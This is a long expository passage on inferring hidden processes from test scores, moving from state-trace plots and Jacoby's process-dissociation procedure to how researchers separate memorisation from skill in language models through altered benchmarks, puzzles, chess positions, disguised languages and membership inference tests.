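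A single-system model uses the same core equations for both tasks, and its predictions form a system in this sense. A multiple-systems model contains at least two such systems, with at least one parameter that affects some of them but not others. A further function, $h$, combines their outputs into the predicted score $P$ on each task:

$$P(T_i) = h\big[g_1(T_i,\theta),\,g_2(T_i,\theta),\dots,g_N(T_i,\theta)\big]$$

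$N$ is the number of systems. The function $h$ might, for example, select the most confident system on each trial or blend the systems' outputs.

With these definitions, they proved that single-system and multiple-systems models can produce exactly the same plots, apart from plots that contain horizontal or vertical lines. Half of the proof is very short. Take any plot from a multiple-systems model, with scores $x$ and $y$, and define two new parameters as $\theta_1 = x+y$ and $\theta_2 = x-y$. Then

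$$x = \frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{\theta_1-\theta_2}{2}$$

Changing either parameter alone changes both scores, so this counts as a single-system model, and it reproduces the plot exactly.

The proof also exposes a weakness in the definition. A kettle and a toaster would count as one system if someone described them by the sum and difference of their temperatures. Ashby and Bamber acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that the imitating model makes psychological sense, so they add examples from existing theories. Psychologists generally regard the generalized context model as a single-system model and COVIS as a two-system one. Both can produce a rising curve, a hill, two separate curves or a scatter of points, depending on which parameters vary. These examples are more persuasive than the theorem because neither model was invented to imitate the other.

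The exception for horizontal and vertical lines has little practical use. A perfectly horizontal line would mean that a manipulation changed one score and had no effect on the other, which is impossible in a single system as defined. But no experiment can distinguish a flat line from one with a tiny slope, which is the usual difficulty with claims that an ability is spared.

A single rising curve excludes a crossover but not single dissociations. In experiment 1 above, one minute of study in a noisy room impaired recognition much more than classification, but the points still fitted a rising curve. Ashby and Bamber therefore reject the claim that the dissociations in the COVIS literature "disappear". The effects are still in the data, and most were single dissociations from the start. Stephens and colleagues were testing the inference from each effect to a second varying quantity, and the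 re-analysis removed that inference.

Some researchers still connect these plots with systems. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, for example, describes state-trace analysis as a tool for identifying "dissociable sub-systems". Ashby and Bamber argue that the analysis can only show whether more than one parameter varied.

### A plot for a neural network

For a neural network, one axis could show accuracy on training items and the other accuracy on new items. Each point could be a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from a model of a particular size. Researchers can save as many checkpoints as they have storage for, so they can get far more points than most experiments on people provide. The following numbers are invented for illustration and give the percentage accuracy on training items first, then on new items.

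| Checkpoint | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 30, 28 | 40, 37 |
| Middle | 45, 41 | 60, 52 |
| Late | 55, 49 | 90, 45 |

The first five points, in order of training accuracy, lie on a rising curve. On these points alone, the large model could be further along the same path as the small one. At the large model's last checkpoint, accuracy on training items has risen sharply while accuracy on new items has fallen. Under the stricter version of the method, this would be evidence that a second quantity had changed. But a single quantity, such as how closely the model fits its training data, might first improve accuracy on new items and then harm it, in which case all six points could lie on one curve that rises and then falls.

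Training the small model for longer would help to decide whether a single quantity explains both scores. Suppose it then matched the large model's 90% on the training items but reached only 35% on new ones. If training accuracy always rises with the supposed single quantity, that quantity can't produce two different accuracies on new items at the same training accuracy. At least two quantities must therefore vary, and the extra size must do something that extra training does not. This would not show that the large model has separate systems for memorising and generalising. The nearest-neighbour program from earlier sections has only one store, yet it can produce a crossover, which no single rising curve can fit.

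Researchers who use such plots should look at individual training runs before averaging them. If some runs fail to learn the task, the averages can suggest that a second quantity varies when it doesn't vary within any run. A third test, such as accuracy on reworded training items, could also help. If only two quantities vary, the points in a three-dimensional plot should lie on a surface, so points that fill a volume would be evidence of a third quantity.

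## How much of a test score comes from memory?

A state-trace plot can show that something besides memory strength varied between conditions, but not how much each source contributed to a score. In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed the process-dissociation procedure to estimate these contributions. He doubted that any test measures only one process, so he gave people the same task under two instructions rather than comparing a memory test with a test of something else. One instruction let two sources of an answer work together, and the other set them against each other. He calculated each source's contribution from the two scores.

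### The same task with opposite instructions

*In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) describes a version with words. People study a list and later see the first few letters of each word, such as "mot" for "motel". In the inclusion test, they try to recall a studied word that fits, and if they can't, they write the first word that comes to mind. In the exclusion test, they must complete the letters with a word that was not on the list.

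Someone might write "motel" because they recollect studying it, with probability $R$, or because it comes to mind automatically, with probability $A$. In the inclusion test either is enough. In the exclusion test, people who recollect the word will avoid it, so they write it only if it comes to mind without recollection. If the two sources are independent, the probabilities of writing a studied word in the inclusion test ($I$) and the exclusion test ($E$) are

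$$I = R + A(1-R), \qquad E = A(1-R)$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $R$, and then $A$ follows:

$$R = I - E, \qquad A = \frac{E}{1-R}$$

Independence here means stochastic independence: whether someone recollects a word says nothing about whether it would also have come to mind automatically.

In one experiment, some people studied the list with full attention and others did a second task while studying. The estimate of $R$ was 0.25 with full attention and 0.00 with divided attention, while the estimate of $A$ was nearly the same (0.47 and 0.46). These estimates imply that people with full attention wrote studied words about 60% of the time in the inclusion test and 35% in the exclusion test, while distracted people wrote them 46% of the time in both. In the exclusion test, distracted people therefore used more of the words they were supposed to avoid, which is hard to explain if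 distraction simply weakened all their memory.

In *Attention, memory and consciousness*, a review of Jacoby's work, Balota (2026) reports that this pattern was common. Across 20 studies of factors such as divided attention and ageing, the average effect was 0.24 on $R$ and 0.002 on the automatic estimate.

The procedure also works outside memory research. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in and try to ignore the word itself. Reading the word and seeing its colour lead to the same answer when "red" is printed in red, but to different answers when it is printed in blue. Lindsay and Jacoby treated matching words as the inclusion condition and conflicting words as the exclusion condition. The estimated contribution of reading was 0.56 when most words matched their colours and 0.30 when most conflicted. The estimated contribution of colour hardly changed, at 0.84 and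 0.88.

### Three ways for two sources to overlap

Two scores can determine only two unknowns, and the rate at which both sources succeed on the same item is a third. Hirshman (1998), in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*, points out that a model that doesn't assume independence needs an extra parameter for this overlap, which gives it more parameters than scores. Researchers with only the two scores must therefore assume something about the overlap.

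*A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists three assumptions that psychologists have made about recollection and familiarity: independence, exclusivity and redundancy. Under exclusivity, people recognise an item by one process or the other, but never both. Under redundancy, which Joordens and Merikle defended in 1993, the items people recollect are only some of the items they find familiar.

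Each assumption gives a different formula for $A$. Under exclusivity, $A$ equals the exclusion score. Under redundancy, any word that people recollect would also have come to mind automatically, so $A$ equals the inclusion score. The table applies all three formulas to the experiment on divided attention.

| Assumption | Formula | $A$ with full attention | $A$ with divided attention |
|---|---|---|---|
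| Exclusivity | $A = E$ | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Independence | $A = E/(1-R)$ | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Redundancy | $A = I$ | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Dividing attention appears to strengthen, weaken or have no effect on automatic memory, depending on the assumption. The estimates of $R$ are the same in every row. The inclusion score counts the words that either source supplies, and the exclusion score counts those that only the automatic source supplies, so subtracting the second from the first always gives the share of words people recollect.

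This still requires each source to work equally well in both tests. Balota calls that another strong assumption, because the two processes might affect each other or people might use a further decision process to weigh them.

According to the meta-analysis, the evidence has long weighed against exclusivity, but choosing between the other two has been harder. *Turning the process-dissociation procedure inside-out* (2010) still described a disagreement over whether conscious and unconscious influences come from independent or interacting systems. Stochastic independence would not settle how many systems there are. Two entirely separate systems could both do well on easy items, and their successes would then be correlated.

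### A false effect from easy and hard items

Partial overlap can also mislead. Suppose half the words on a list are easy and half are hard. After a long study period, both $R$ and $A$ are 0.8 for the easy words and 0.2 for the hard ones. After a short one, $R$ drops to 0.4 for the easy words and 0.1 for the hard ones, while $A$ stays the same.

| | Inclusion score | Exclusion score | Estimated $R$ | Estimated $A$ | True average $A$ |
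|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long study | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Short study | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The estimates of $R$ are correct, but both estimates of $A$ are too low. They also suggest that studying for longer weakens automatic memory, although it had no effect on automatic memory at all. For any single word, the two sources are independent. The error comes from averaging over words that are easy for both sources and words that are hard for both. In general,

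$$\text{estimated } A = \bar{A} - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R,A)}{1-\bar{R}}$$

where the bars denote averages over items, and the covariance is positive if the same items tend to be easy for both sources. In the long-study condition it is 0.09, so the estimate is too low by 0.09/0.5, or 0.18.

Curran and Hintzman (1995), in *Violations of the Independence Assumption in Process Dissociation*, reported this pattern in real data. When they showed people the words for longer, $R$ rose and $A$ fell. They also found correlations between $R$ and $A$ in every experiment and warned against taking other results from the procedure at face value.

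Jacoby and colleagues replied that even extremely high correlations across items would probably have trivial effects, and would not affect some conditions more than others. Under the formula, if the correlation is perfect, the average $R$ is 0.25, and both probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 across items, the estimate of $A$ will be too low by 0.12. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the error is only about 0.01. So whether the effect is trivial depends on how much the words differ, which researchers can investigate.

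In another reply, which Balota describes, Jacoby and Shrout argued that correlations appear only after averaging across items or people, while the equations concern one person's response to one item. This is a fair objection to using Curran and Hintzman's correlations to test independence, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate, because researchers usually calculate them from averages too. In the example above, the estimates are wrong even though the sources are independent for every word.

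Jacoby also thought that Curran and Hintzman's instructions had encouraged a different strategy, in which people wait for a word to come to mind and then check whether they recognise it. Suppose a studied word comes to mind half the time, and people recognise a share $c$ of these words. They will write half the studied words in the inclusion test and $0.5(1-c)$ of them in the exclusion test. If longer study raises $c$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the equations' estimate of $R$ rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and their estimate of $A$ falls from 0.44 to 0.29, even though words come to mind as often as before.

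Jacoby replicated Curran and Hintzman's results when he used their instructions. When he used instructions that discouraged checking, the results fitted the independence assumption. This is good evidence that the strategy mattered, but it also exposes a weakness of the procedure. Researchers can't tell from the two scores which strategy people used, because the equations will turn almost any pair of scores into estimates.

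Defenders have also argued that the estimates support independence, because $A$ often stays constant when $R$ changes. Hirshman gives several reasons to doubt this. If a factor has no effect on automatic memory, a good measure of automatic memory should stay constant whether or not it is independent of recollection. $A$ can also stay steady because people who remember the list better tend to score higher on inclusion and lower on exclusion, which shrinks both the top and bottom of the fraction $E/(1-R)$. For example, if $I$ rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and $E$ falls from 0.35 to 0.26, $A$ stays at about 0.47. Hirshman recommends collecting data rich enough to fit a model that includes the covariance, then checking whether setting the covariance to zero makes the fit significantly worse.

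### Memory and skill on a benchmark

People who test language models have a similar problem, because many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) are public, and a model may have trained on the questions and answers. It can then answer from memory or from skill, meaning whatever would let it answer without having trained on that question. Testers often try to rule out memory by using new or altered questions. In 2024, for instance, GSM1k tested models on newly written school maths problems, and GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in existing ones.

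Suppose, in an invented example, that a model scores 85% on the published questions and 70% on altered ones. If memory of the published questions is no help with the altered ones, and these are equally hard, the model can answer 70% of the questions by skill. The published score is then like an inclusion score, because either source is enough:

$$0.85 = S + M - (\text{share answerable both ways})$$

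$S$ is 0.70, and $M$ is the share of questions the model could answer from memory. The value of $M$ depends on the overlap.

| Relation between memory and skill | Answerable both ways | Answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0% | 15% |
| Independent | 35% | 50% |
| Fully overlapping | 70% | 85% |

The 15-point gap is the share of questions that the model answers correctly only because of memory. The share it has memorised could be much larger, because the gap excludes memorised questions that it would have answered correctly anyway.

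The overlap between skill and memory is unlikely to be exactly what independence predicts, because a well-known question may appear on more web pages and also be easier. Suppose half the benchmark is easy and half is hard. The model can answer 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones by skill, and all of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones from memory. If skill and memory are independent within each half, the model still scores 85% on the published questions and 70% on the altered ones. But it can answer 70% of the questions from memory, while the independence formula gives 50%.

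The gap also shrinks as skill improves. A second model with the same 50% from memory, but enough skill to answer 90% of the questions, would score 95% on the published questions and 90% on the altered ones, a gap of only five points. Comparing the gaps of an old model and a new one therefore doesn't show which has memorised more, even if memory and skill are independent.

Most altered benchmarks also lack the most useful part of Jacoby's design, a test in which the sources lead to different answers. Testers could add one by changing each question so that the old answer is wrong and counting how often the model still gives it. If the correct answer changes from 12 to 15 and the model answers 12, memory is a more likely cause than a random slip. In the example with scores of 85% and 70%, a model that falls back on memory whenever skill fails should give the old answer to about 15% of the altered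 questions. If it rarely does, the altered questions might be harder, or the changes might have stopped the model from retrieving the old answer.

### Altered questions may not be equally hard

Suppose the alterations in the example make the questions ten points harder. The model could then have answered 80% of the originals by skill, so memory accounts for only five points of the gap. Under independence, the share of the originals it could answer from memory falls from 50% to 25%. If the alterations make the questions 15 points harder, the two scores provide no evidence of memory.

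In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 13-billion-weight version of the language model OLMo 2 on ordinary tasks and unusual variants of them. The model either answered directly or worked through the problem in writing first. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Way of answering | Ordinary version | Unusual version |
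|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | Step by step | 82.0 | 25.6 |
| Calculating a formula | Step by step | 89.8 | 39.3 |
| Calculating a formula | Direct | 33.3 | 11.3 |
| Counting items in a list | Step by step | 43.1 | 19.2 |
| Counting items in a list | Direct | 40.5 | 21.4 |
| Capitalising book titles | Step by step | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| Capitalising book titles | Direct | 87.5 | 47.8 |

Li and colleagues see the large falls as a sign that the model relies heavily on memorisation. But the unusual maths problems had longer numbers, decimals or numbers in base 2, and the unusual counting tasks had rarer items or longer lists. People who had never seen either version would also make more mistakes on many of these. A fall from 82.0% to 25.6% could therefore be due mostly to the model's reliance on memorisation or mostly to the tasks being harder.

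The capitalisation task shows that such a comparison can be unreliable. The unusual version asked for a capital at the start of the last word. Accuracy was 40 points lower on this version than on the usual one when the model answered directly, but 26 points higher when it worked step by step. Putting the step-by-step scores into the independence formula gives a memory share of minus 56%. Li and colleagues suggest that the model can retrieve well-known titles whole when it answers directly, and that writing out the steps gives it more chances to make mistakes.

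Rewording a question should not change its difficulty much. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional subjects. They had GPT-4o paraphrase each question, then write another version that described the key people or things instead of naming them. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

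The models differed widely around these averages. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the paraphrases, while GPT-4o, which had written them, rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. With so few questions, each model's score has a standard error of about five points. Describing something instead of naming it also adds a step, because the model has to work out what the description refers to. The results are also inconsistent, because the average fall from the originals to the versions with descriptions is 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, and both averages should summarise the same answers.

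Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate how much contamination (benchmark questions in the training data) adds to scores. They searched the web for 513 questions and found 13.8% of them with their answers. They multiplied this share by the models' accuracy and by 0.4, which gives a gain of about four percentage points. This calculation assumes a value for how much exposure helps instead of measuring it. Questions found on the web may not be in the training data, and a model may not remember the ones that are.

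A better check on difficulty is to give the original and altered questions to a model that finished training before the originals appeared. If it does equally well on both, the alteration probably didn't make the questions harder. This control model should be about as skilled as the one under test, because an alteration may make questions harder for a weak model but not for a strong one.

Researchers who can train models themselves don't need to alter the questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured the 19-point gain from 144 repetitions by comparing a model's scores on benchmark questions it had trained on with its scores on others it had not, so harder wording could not have caused the gain. This is the strongest design for measuring how much exposure inflates a score, but it is rarely possible for the largest models.

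### Small changes to puzzles and code

Logic puzzles make it easier to control difficulty, because a program can generate them. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model must work out who is which from their statements. A small change to one statement can change the solution without changing the number of people.

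They measured memorisation by combining a model's accuracy on the original puzzles with its consistency, the share of the puzzles it solved that it could still solve after the change:

$$\text{memorisation score} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{consistency})$$

One memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not in an altered form. After further training on a set of puzzles, models solved nearly all of them but struggled with slight variations. They also became better at puzzles that were not in the training set. Memorisation and generalisation rose together, so a model with a high memorisation score may still have learned a general skill.

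Ordinary inconsistency also raises the memorisation score. Suppose a model has no memory of any puzzle and solves each one, original or altered, with a probability of 50%. It will solve the original and fail the altered version a quarter of the time, giving a memorisation score of 0.25. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the share of puzzles where the model fails the original but solves the altered version. That leaves the difference between its accuracy on the originals and its accuracy on the altered versions, which in this case is zero.

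In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to eight models that write and analyse computer code. They made increasingly strong changes to questions from 19 benchmarks, keeping the changes small enough that a person would ignore or overlook them. They defined a model's sensitivity as the largest fall in performance from one level of change to the next. They expected performance to drop sharply after a tiny change if the model had memorised the answers, and gradually if it was using learned patterns.

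StarCoder's sensitivity to changes in a question reached 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems that was part of its training data. This fits memorisation well, but Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also be sensitive because it knows too little about the subject to cope with the changed question.

Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, two widely used benchmarks that researchers had suspected were in the models' training data. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may be generalising, but a model trained on a text thousands of times might still reproduce it after a few letters change. And a model that already does badly on a question can't do much worse.

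### Chess positions that rarely occur

Another approach keeps the task the same and makes the material less familiar. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 chess positions. A third of the positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position, and did not occur in the database. For the rest, a program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

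A chess engine measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, with a maximum of 1,000, which was also the score for an illegal move. All the models played worse as the positions became less familiar. In the scattered positions, models that did little or no reasoning before answering did no better than a program that chose legal moves at random. More reasoning helped GPT-5, but the relative benefit per token was smaller in unfamiliar positions. The newest model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026 and ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so the results provide little evidence about what the strongest current models can do.

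A model's average score could match random play even if its legal moves were much better, because the random program never makes an illegal move. A model that makes illegal moves in 30% of positions loses an average of 300 points from those moves alone.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence. Models made them far more often in unfamiliar positions, although the rules are the same in every position. The models therefore do not apply the rules equally reliably everywhere, but this does not show that they played legally in familiar positions by remembering moves. The rules may be harder to follow in some positions than in others. For example, a player in check cannot make most of the moves that would normally be legal. If the player to move was in check more often in the unfamiliar positions, a model that sometimes overlooked check would make more illegal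 moves there without relying on memory anywhere. Comparing positions with the same number of legal moves would test this.

### Disguised languages

In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) tested whether models can work out a language's grammar from examples. They gave a model sentences in an unnamed language with English translations and asked it questions such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. The main test had 22 such questions for 195 languages. They used two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and a closed one, GPT-5.6 Luna.

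Even when the languages' names were left out, the models correctly identified between 59% and 80% of the languages from 16 pairs of sentences, so they could answer from what they already knew about the grammar. Knowing the grammar is different from remembering a test question, but it raises the same doubt about whether the models worked out their answers from the examples.

The models made little use of the translations. With up to 128 pairs, removing the English sentences or shuffling them so they no longer matched changed the open models' accuracy by at most 0.6 points. A third of Qwen3.6's answers mentioned the mismatch, but its accuracy was just as high. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 82.6% of the questions correctly when given only the language's name, and adding the sentences hardly raised its accuracy.

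The team then disguised 127 Latin-alphabet languages using a cipher that replaced vowels with other vowels, consonants with other consonants, and accents with other accents. The models had named between 58% and 80% of these languages in plain text, but could name no more than 4% after the change. An advantage of this design is that it checks whether the alteration blocks memory, which nobody does for most altered benchmarks.

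Under the cipher, with 128 pairs, shuffling the translations lowered Gemma 4's score by 5.3 points and Qwen3.6's by 6.1. Shuffling had a negligible effect when the models could recognise the language, so these drops are good evidence that the models had changed how they answered. This conclusion doesn't require estimating how much memory contributes or assuming that memory and reasoning are independent.

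When given translations, the models seem to have copied the grammar of the language they could read instead of working out the grammar of the disguised one. English translations helped almost only where the disguised language had the same grammar as English, and translations into other languages also helped almost only where the grammars matched. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb at the end, Gemma 4 classified 74% of the languages that don't do this as verb-final, compared with 15% when it saw no translations.

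If testers subtract memory from a score and treat the rest as skill, they will count a shortcut such as copying Japanese grammar as skill whenever it gives the right answer. The team found this shortcut only because they could compare languages that shared a feature against those that did not.

The cipher also made the text about 1.3 times as long in tokens, so the disguised sentences may have been harder to process. A further test avoided this by dropping the cipher and using 24 languages that none of the models could reliably name. Neither open model scored better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. However, this test covered all 195 features in the grammar database, not just the 22 that the team had chosen because sentences should reveal them.

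### Conclusions that do not need independence

If the altered questions are as hard as the originals, and memory of the originals neither helps nor hurts on them, the two scores put limits on memory whatever the overlap. Writing $I$ for the published score and $S$ for the altered one,

$$I - S \le M \le I$$

A model that scores 85% and 70% could answer between 15% and 85% of the test from memory. A second model that scores 60% and 55% could answer between 5% and 60% from memory. These ranges overlap, so either model might have memorised more. It is still safe to conclude that memory inflated the first model's score by 15 points and the second's by five.

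Sometimes the two models' ranges don't overlap. A model that scores 95% on the published questions and 25% on the altered ones must be able to answer at least 70% of the published questions from memory, which is more than the second model's maximum of 60%. The same reasoning applies to Jacoby's experiment. Automatic memory, $A$, was between 0.35 and 0.60 with full attention and 0.46 with divided attention, so it may or may not have changed. But recollection fell from 0.25 to zero under any assumption about how much it overlaps with automatic memory.

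A gap of zero shows that memory has not inflated the score, but not how much the model has memorised. A model that scores 80% on both versions could have memorised none of the questions or every question it can solve. Deleting a question from the training data would not show which, because the model would still answer it correctly by skill. To detect memorisation in this case, researchers need a test that skill alone cannot pass, such as asking the model to tell questions from its training data apart from new ones of the same kind.

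## Can a network tell what it was trained on, and what does that reveal?

Membership inference means judging from a model's outputs whether an item was in its training data. Items in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. This is the closest counterpart to a human recognition test, but it is only an analogy. A person taking a recognition test answers "old" or "new", whereas a language model only assigns probabilities to text, and the tester decides how high a probability must be to count as "old". A better method of judging can therefore raise the score without any change to the model.

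The simplest method uses the model's loss on a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A low loss means that the model found the text easy to predict, which may be because it trained on it.

### Recognition after one exposure

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, copied the design of a 1967 experiment on people. He took 600 sentences from recent blog posts and trained 19 existing language models on them. He paired each sentence with a new one from the same blogs, and scored a model as correct if its loss was lower on the sentence it had trained on. After seeing each sentence once, every model did better than the people in 1967. Accuracy stayed very high even when the new sentence was a paraphrase of the original or differed from it by one synonym.

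Recall took longer to develop than recognition. Most models needed three exposures to a sentence before they could complete it almost perfectly from its first half. Recall was also more fragile. When Orhan then trained one model on news articles, its recall of the blog sentences fell steeply within about ten updates, while its recognition of them declined much less. Its recall of random word sequences fell to chance, but its loss was still lower on the studied sequences than on new ones.

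This is a dissociation between recognition and recall in a network with one set of weights. A single quantity, the probability the network assigns to text, can explain it. Recall requires the right token to be the most probable at every step, whereas recognition only requires the studied text to be slightly more probable than the text it is compared with.

Orhan tested the models under conditions that favoured memory, straight after they had trained on a few hundred sentences and with the training settings that gave the best memory scores. In ordinary training, a text is one of millions or billions, and much more text usually follows it.

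### Recognition in longer training runs

Results from longer training runs are much weaker. Researchers usually report them as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used one of the strongest known methods. They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a collection of web texts, so that about half of these models had seen any given text. They then checked whether the target model's loss on the text looked more like that of the models that had seen it or of those that hadn't. For target models of 10 million to one billion weights trained on their data once, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. Repetition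 raised the AUC, in one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a language model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training in the original order, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. They paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. For comparison, they used the developers' own model, which had trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

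The table gives the AUC for 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once.

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing, using only the loss | 0.519 |
| Nothing, using the best of several other scores | 0.566 |
| The same model before this stage of training | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 |
| The twin | 0.767 |

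Recognition is easier after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised data set. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a new method with an average AUC of 0.826 across six data sets, compared with about 0.6 for methods without a reference model.

### Traces that a recognition test misses

Training on the inserted documents clearly affected the retrained OLMo model. Their average log-probability per token rose by 0.0221 more than their partners', which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. A tester who had only the retrained model and its loss would still have concluded that recognition was close to chance.

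Loss alone barely separates trained texts from new ones because it mostly reflects how hard a text is to predict. An easy text that the model has never seen can have a lower loss than a difficult one it trained on. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.519 would mean that training had shifted them by only about 7% of a standard deviation. Subtracting the twin's loss removes most of the differences in difficulty, and the shift then looks closer to a whole standard deviation. Failed recognition therefore shows only that a particular score could not separate old items from new ones. The same caution applies to a patient whose recognition is at chance.

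Even the comparison with the twin rarely identifies a single document. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of flagged documents would be false alarms. But weak evidence from individual documents can add up across a collection, and 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents as a group.

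Timing and repetition also matter. Documents inserted during roughly the first sixth of the stage had kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The share of members caught at the 1% threshold rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight. These percentages are rough because most repetition levels had only about 100 pairs.

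Recognising a training item shows that the item left a trace in the network, but not that the network relies on that trace when it deals with new items. A model can also improve on a text without training on it. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted still gained 0.0421 per token, apparently because the model had trained on so many other papers. Inserting a paper added only a further 0.0232. Most of the improvement on an inserted paper would therefore have happened without the insertion, and a tester who compared scientific papers with non-members from some other source could mistake this general improvement for memory.

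### Classifiers that never consult the model

Many earlier studies reported better recognition, but often did not split old and new items at random. Researchers took old items from sources they knew or suspected were in the training data, then looked for similar texts that were not. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight such data sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each, they built a "blind" classifier that used only the items, without access to the model. These classifiers beat the best published result on all eight.

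WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that only looked for dates in the text caught 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same false positive rate, the best published method, which did use a model, caught 43.2%, and a classifier based on which words occurred in the text caught 94.7%.

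The next table gives the percentage of members caught in three other data sets, with 1% of non-members wrongly flagged.

| Data set | A difference between old and new items | Best method using a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg books | The format of web links in the preface had changed | 18.8 | 55.1 |
| LAION-MI image captions | A program had translated the non-members into English | 2.5 | 8.9 |
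| Scientific papers from two consecutive months | "GPT-4" was about 25 times as common in the later month | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences can be very hard to remove. They remained in the Gutenberg set even though both groups contained only books published between 1850 and 1910, and in LAION-MI even though the captions had been deliberately chosen to be hard to tell apart on average.

Like Palmeri and Flanery's students, who classified dot patterns without any training, a blind classifier shows how well someone could do without the memory that the test is supposed to detect. If it scores high, the published methods' scores are not good evidence that they extracted anything from the models, although they may have. For the two months of scientific papers, the blind classifier's lead is tiny, and the main lesson is that both methods did poorly.

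Das and colleagues recommend testing models whose developers set aside a random part of the data before training. A blind classifier can then beat chance only by luck, so any other success must come from the model. Hayes and colleagues assigned texts at random, as did Banaei and colleagues, so their lower scores are more trustworthy than the AUCs of around 0.8 reported by studies that didn't.

### Reproduction as evidence

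Reproducing a long passage word for word does not prove that a model was trained on that passage, though it looks like stronger evidence than a slightly lower loss. As described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that models could still complete some passages after those passages were removed from the training data, mostly because near-copies remained.

They then produced this effect on purpose, using texts too recent for the models to have seen, such as part of a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text, replacing tokens at short intervals with random ones in some and randomly switching the case of letters in others. A search for runs of tokens shared with the original would find only very short fragments. Yet after brief fine-tuning on the garbled versions, models could complete the originals. Even a model with half a billion weights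 completed one text word for word after training on versions with half the tokens replaced.

The model's output here depends on particular training examples, so it is reasonable to call this memorisation. But the usual check, searching the training data for the passage, fails to detect it. The result is still a problem for anyone who treats a completed passage as proof that the passage was in the data.

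Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that reproduction is good evidence if testers compare it with how often the model reproduces similar text it has never seen. They illustrate the need for this comparison with an extreme case, in which a tester asks a model to repeat a passage already in the prompt. The model will do so almost perfectly whether or not the passage was in its training data.

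Their test gives each passage a score, such as the probability that the model continues it correctly. It then compares the score of a passage $s$ with those of $N$ similar passages that were not in the training data:

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

If 5,000 unseen passages all score lower than $s$, then $\hat p(s)$ is 1/5,001. If $s$ were also an unseen passage of the same kind, it would score highest only about once in 5,000 tries.

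One test used a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training. Given 50 tokens from a passage, the model reproduced the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so a tester who looked only at training passages would have overestimated memorisation. When the model had to reproduce 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data.

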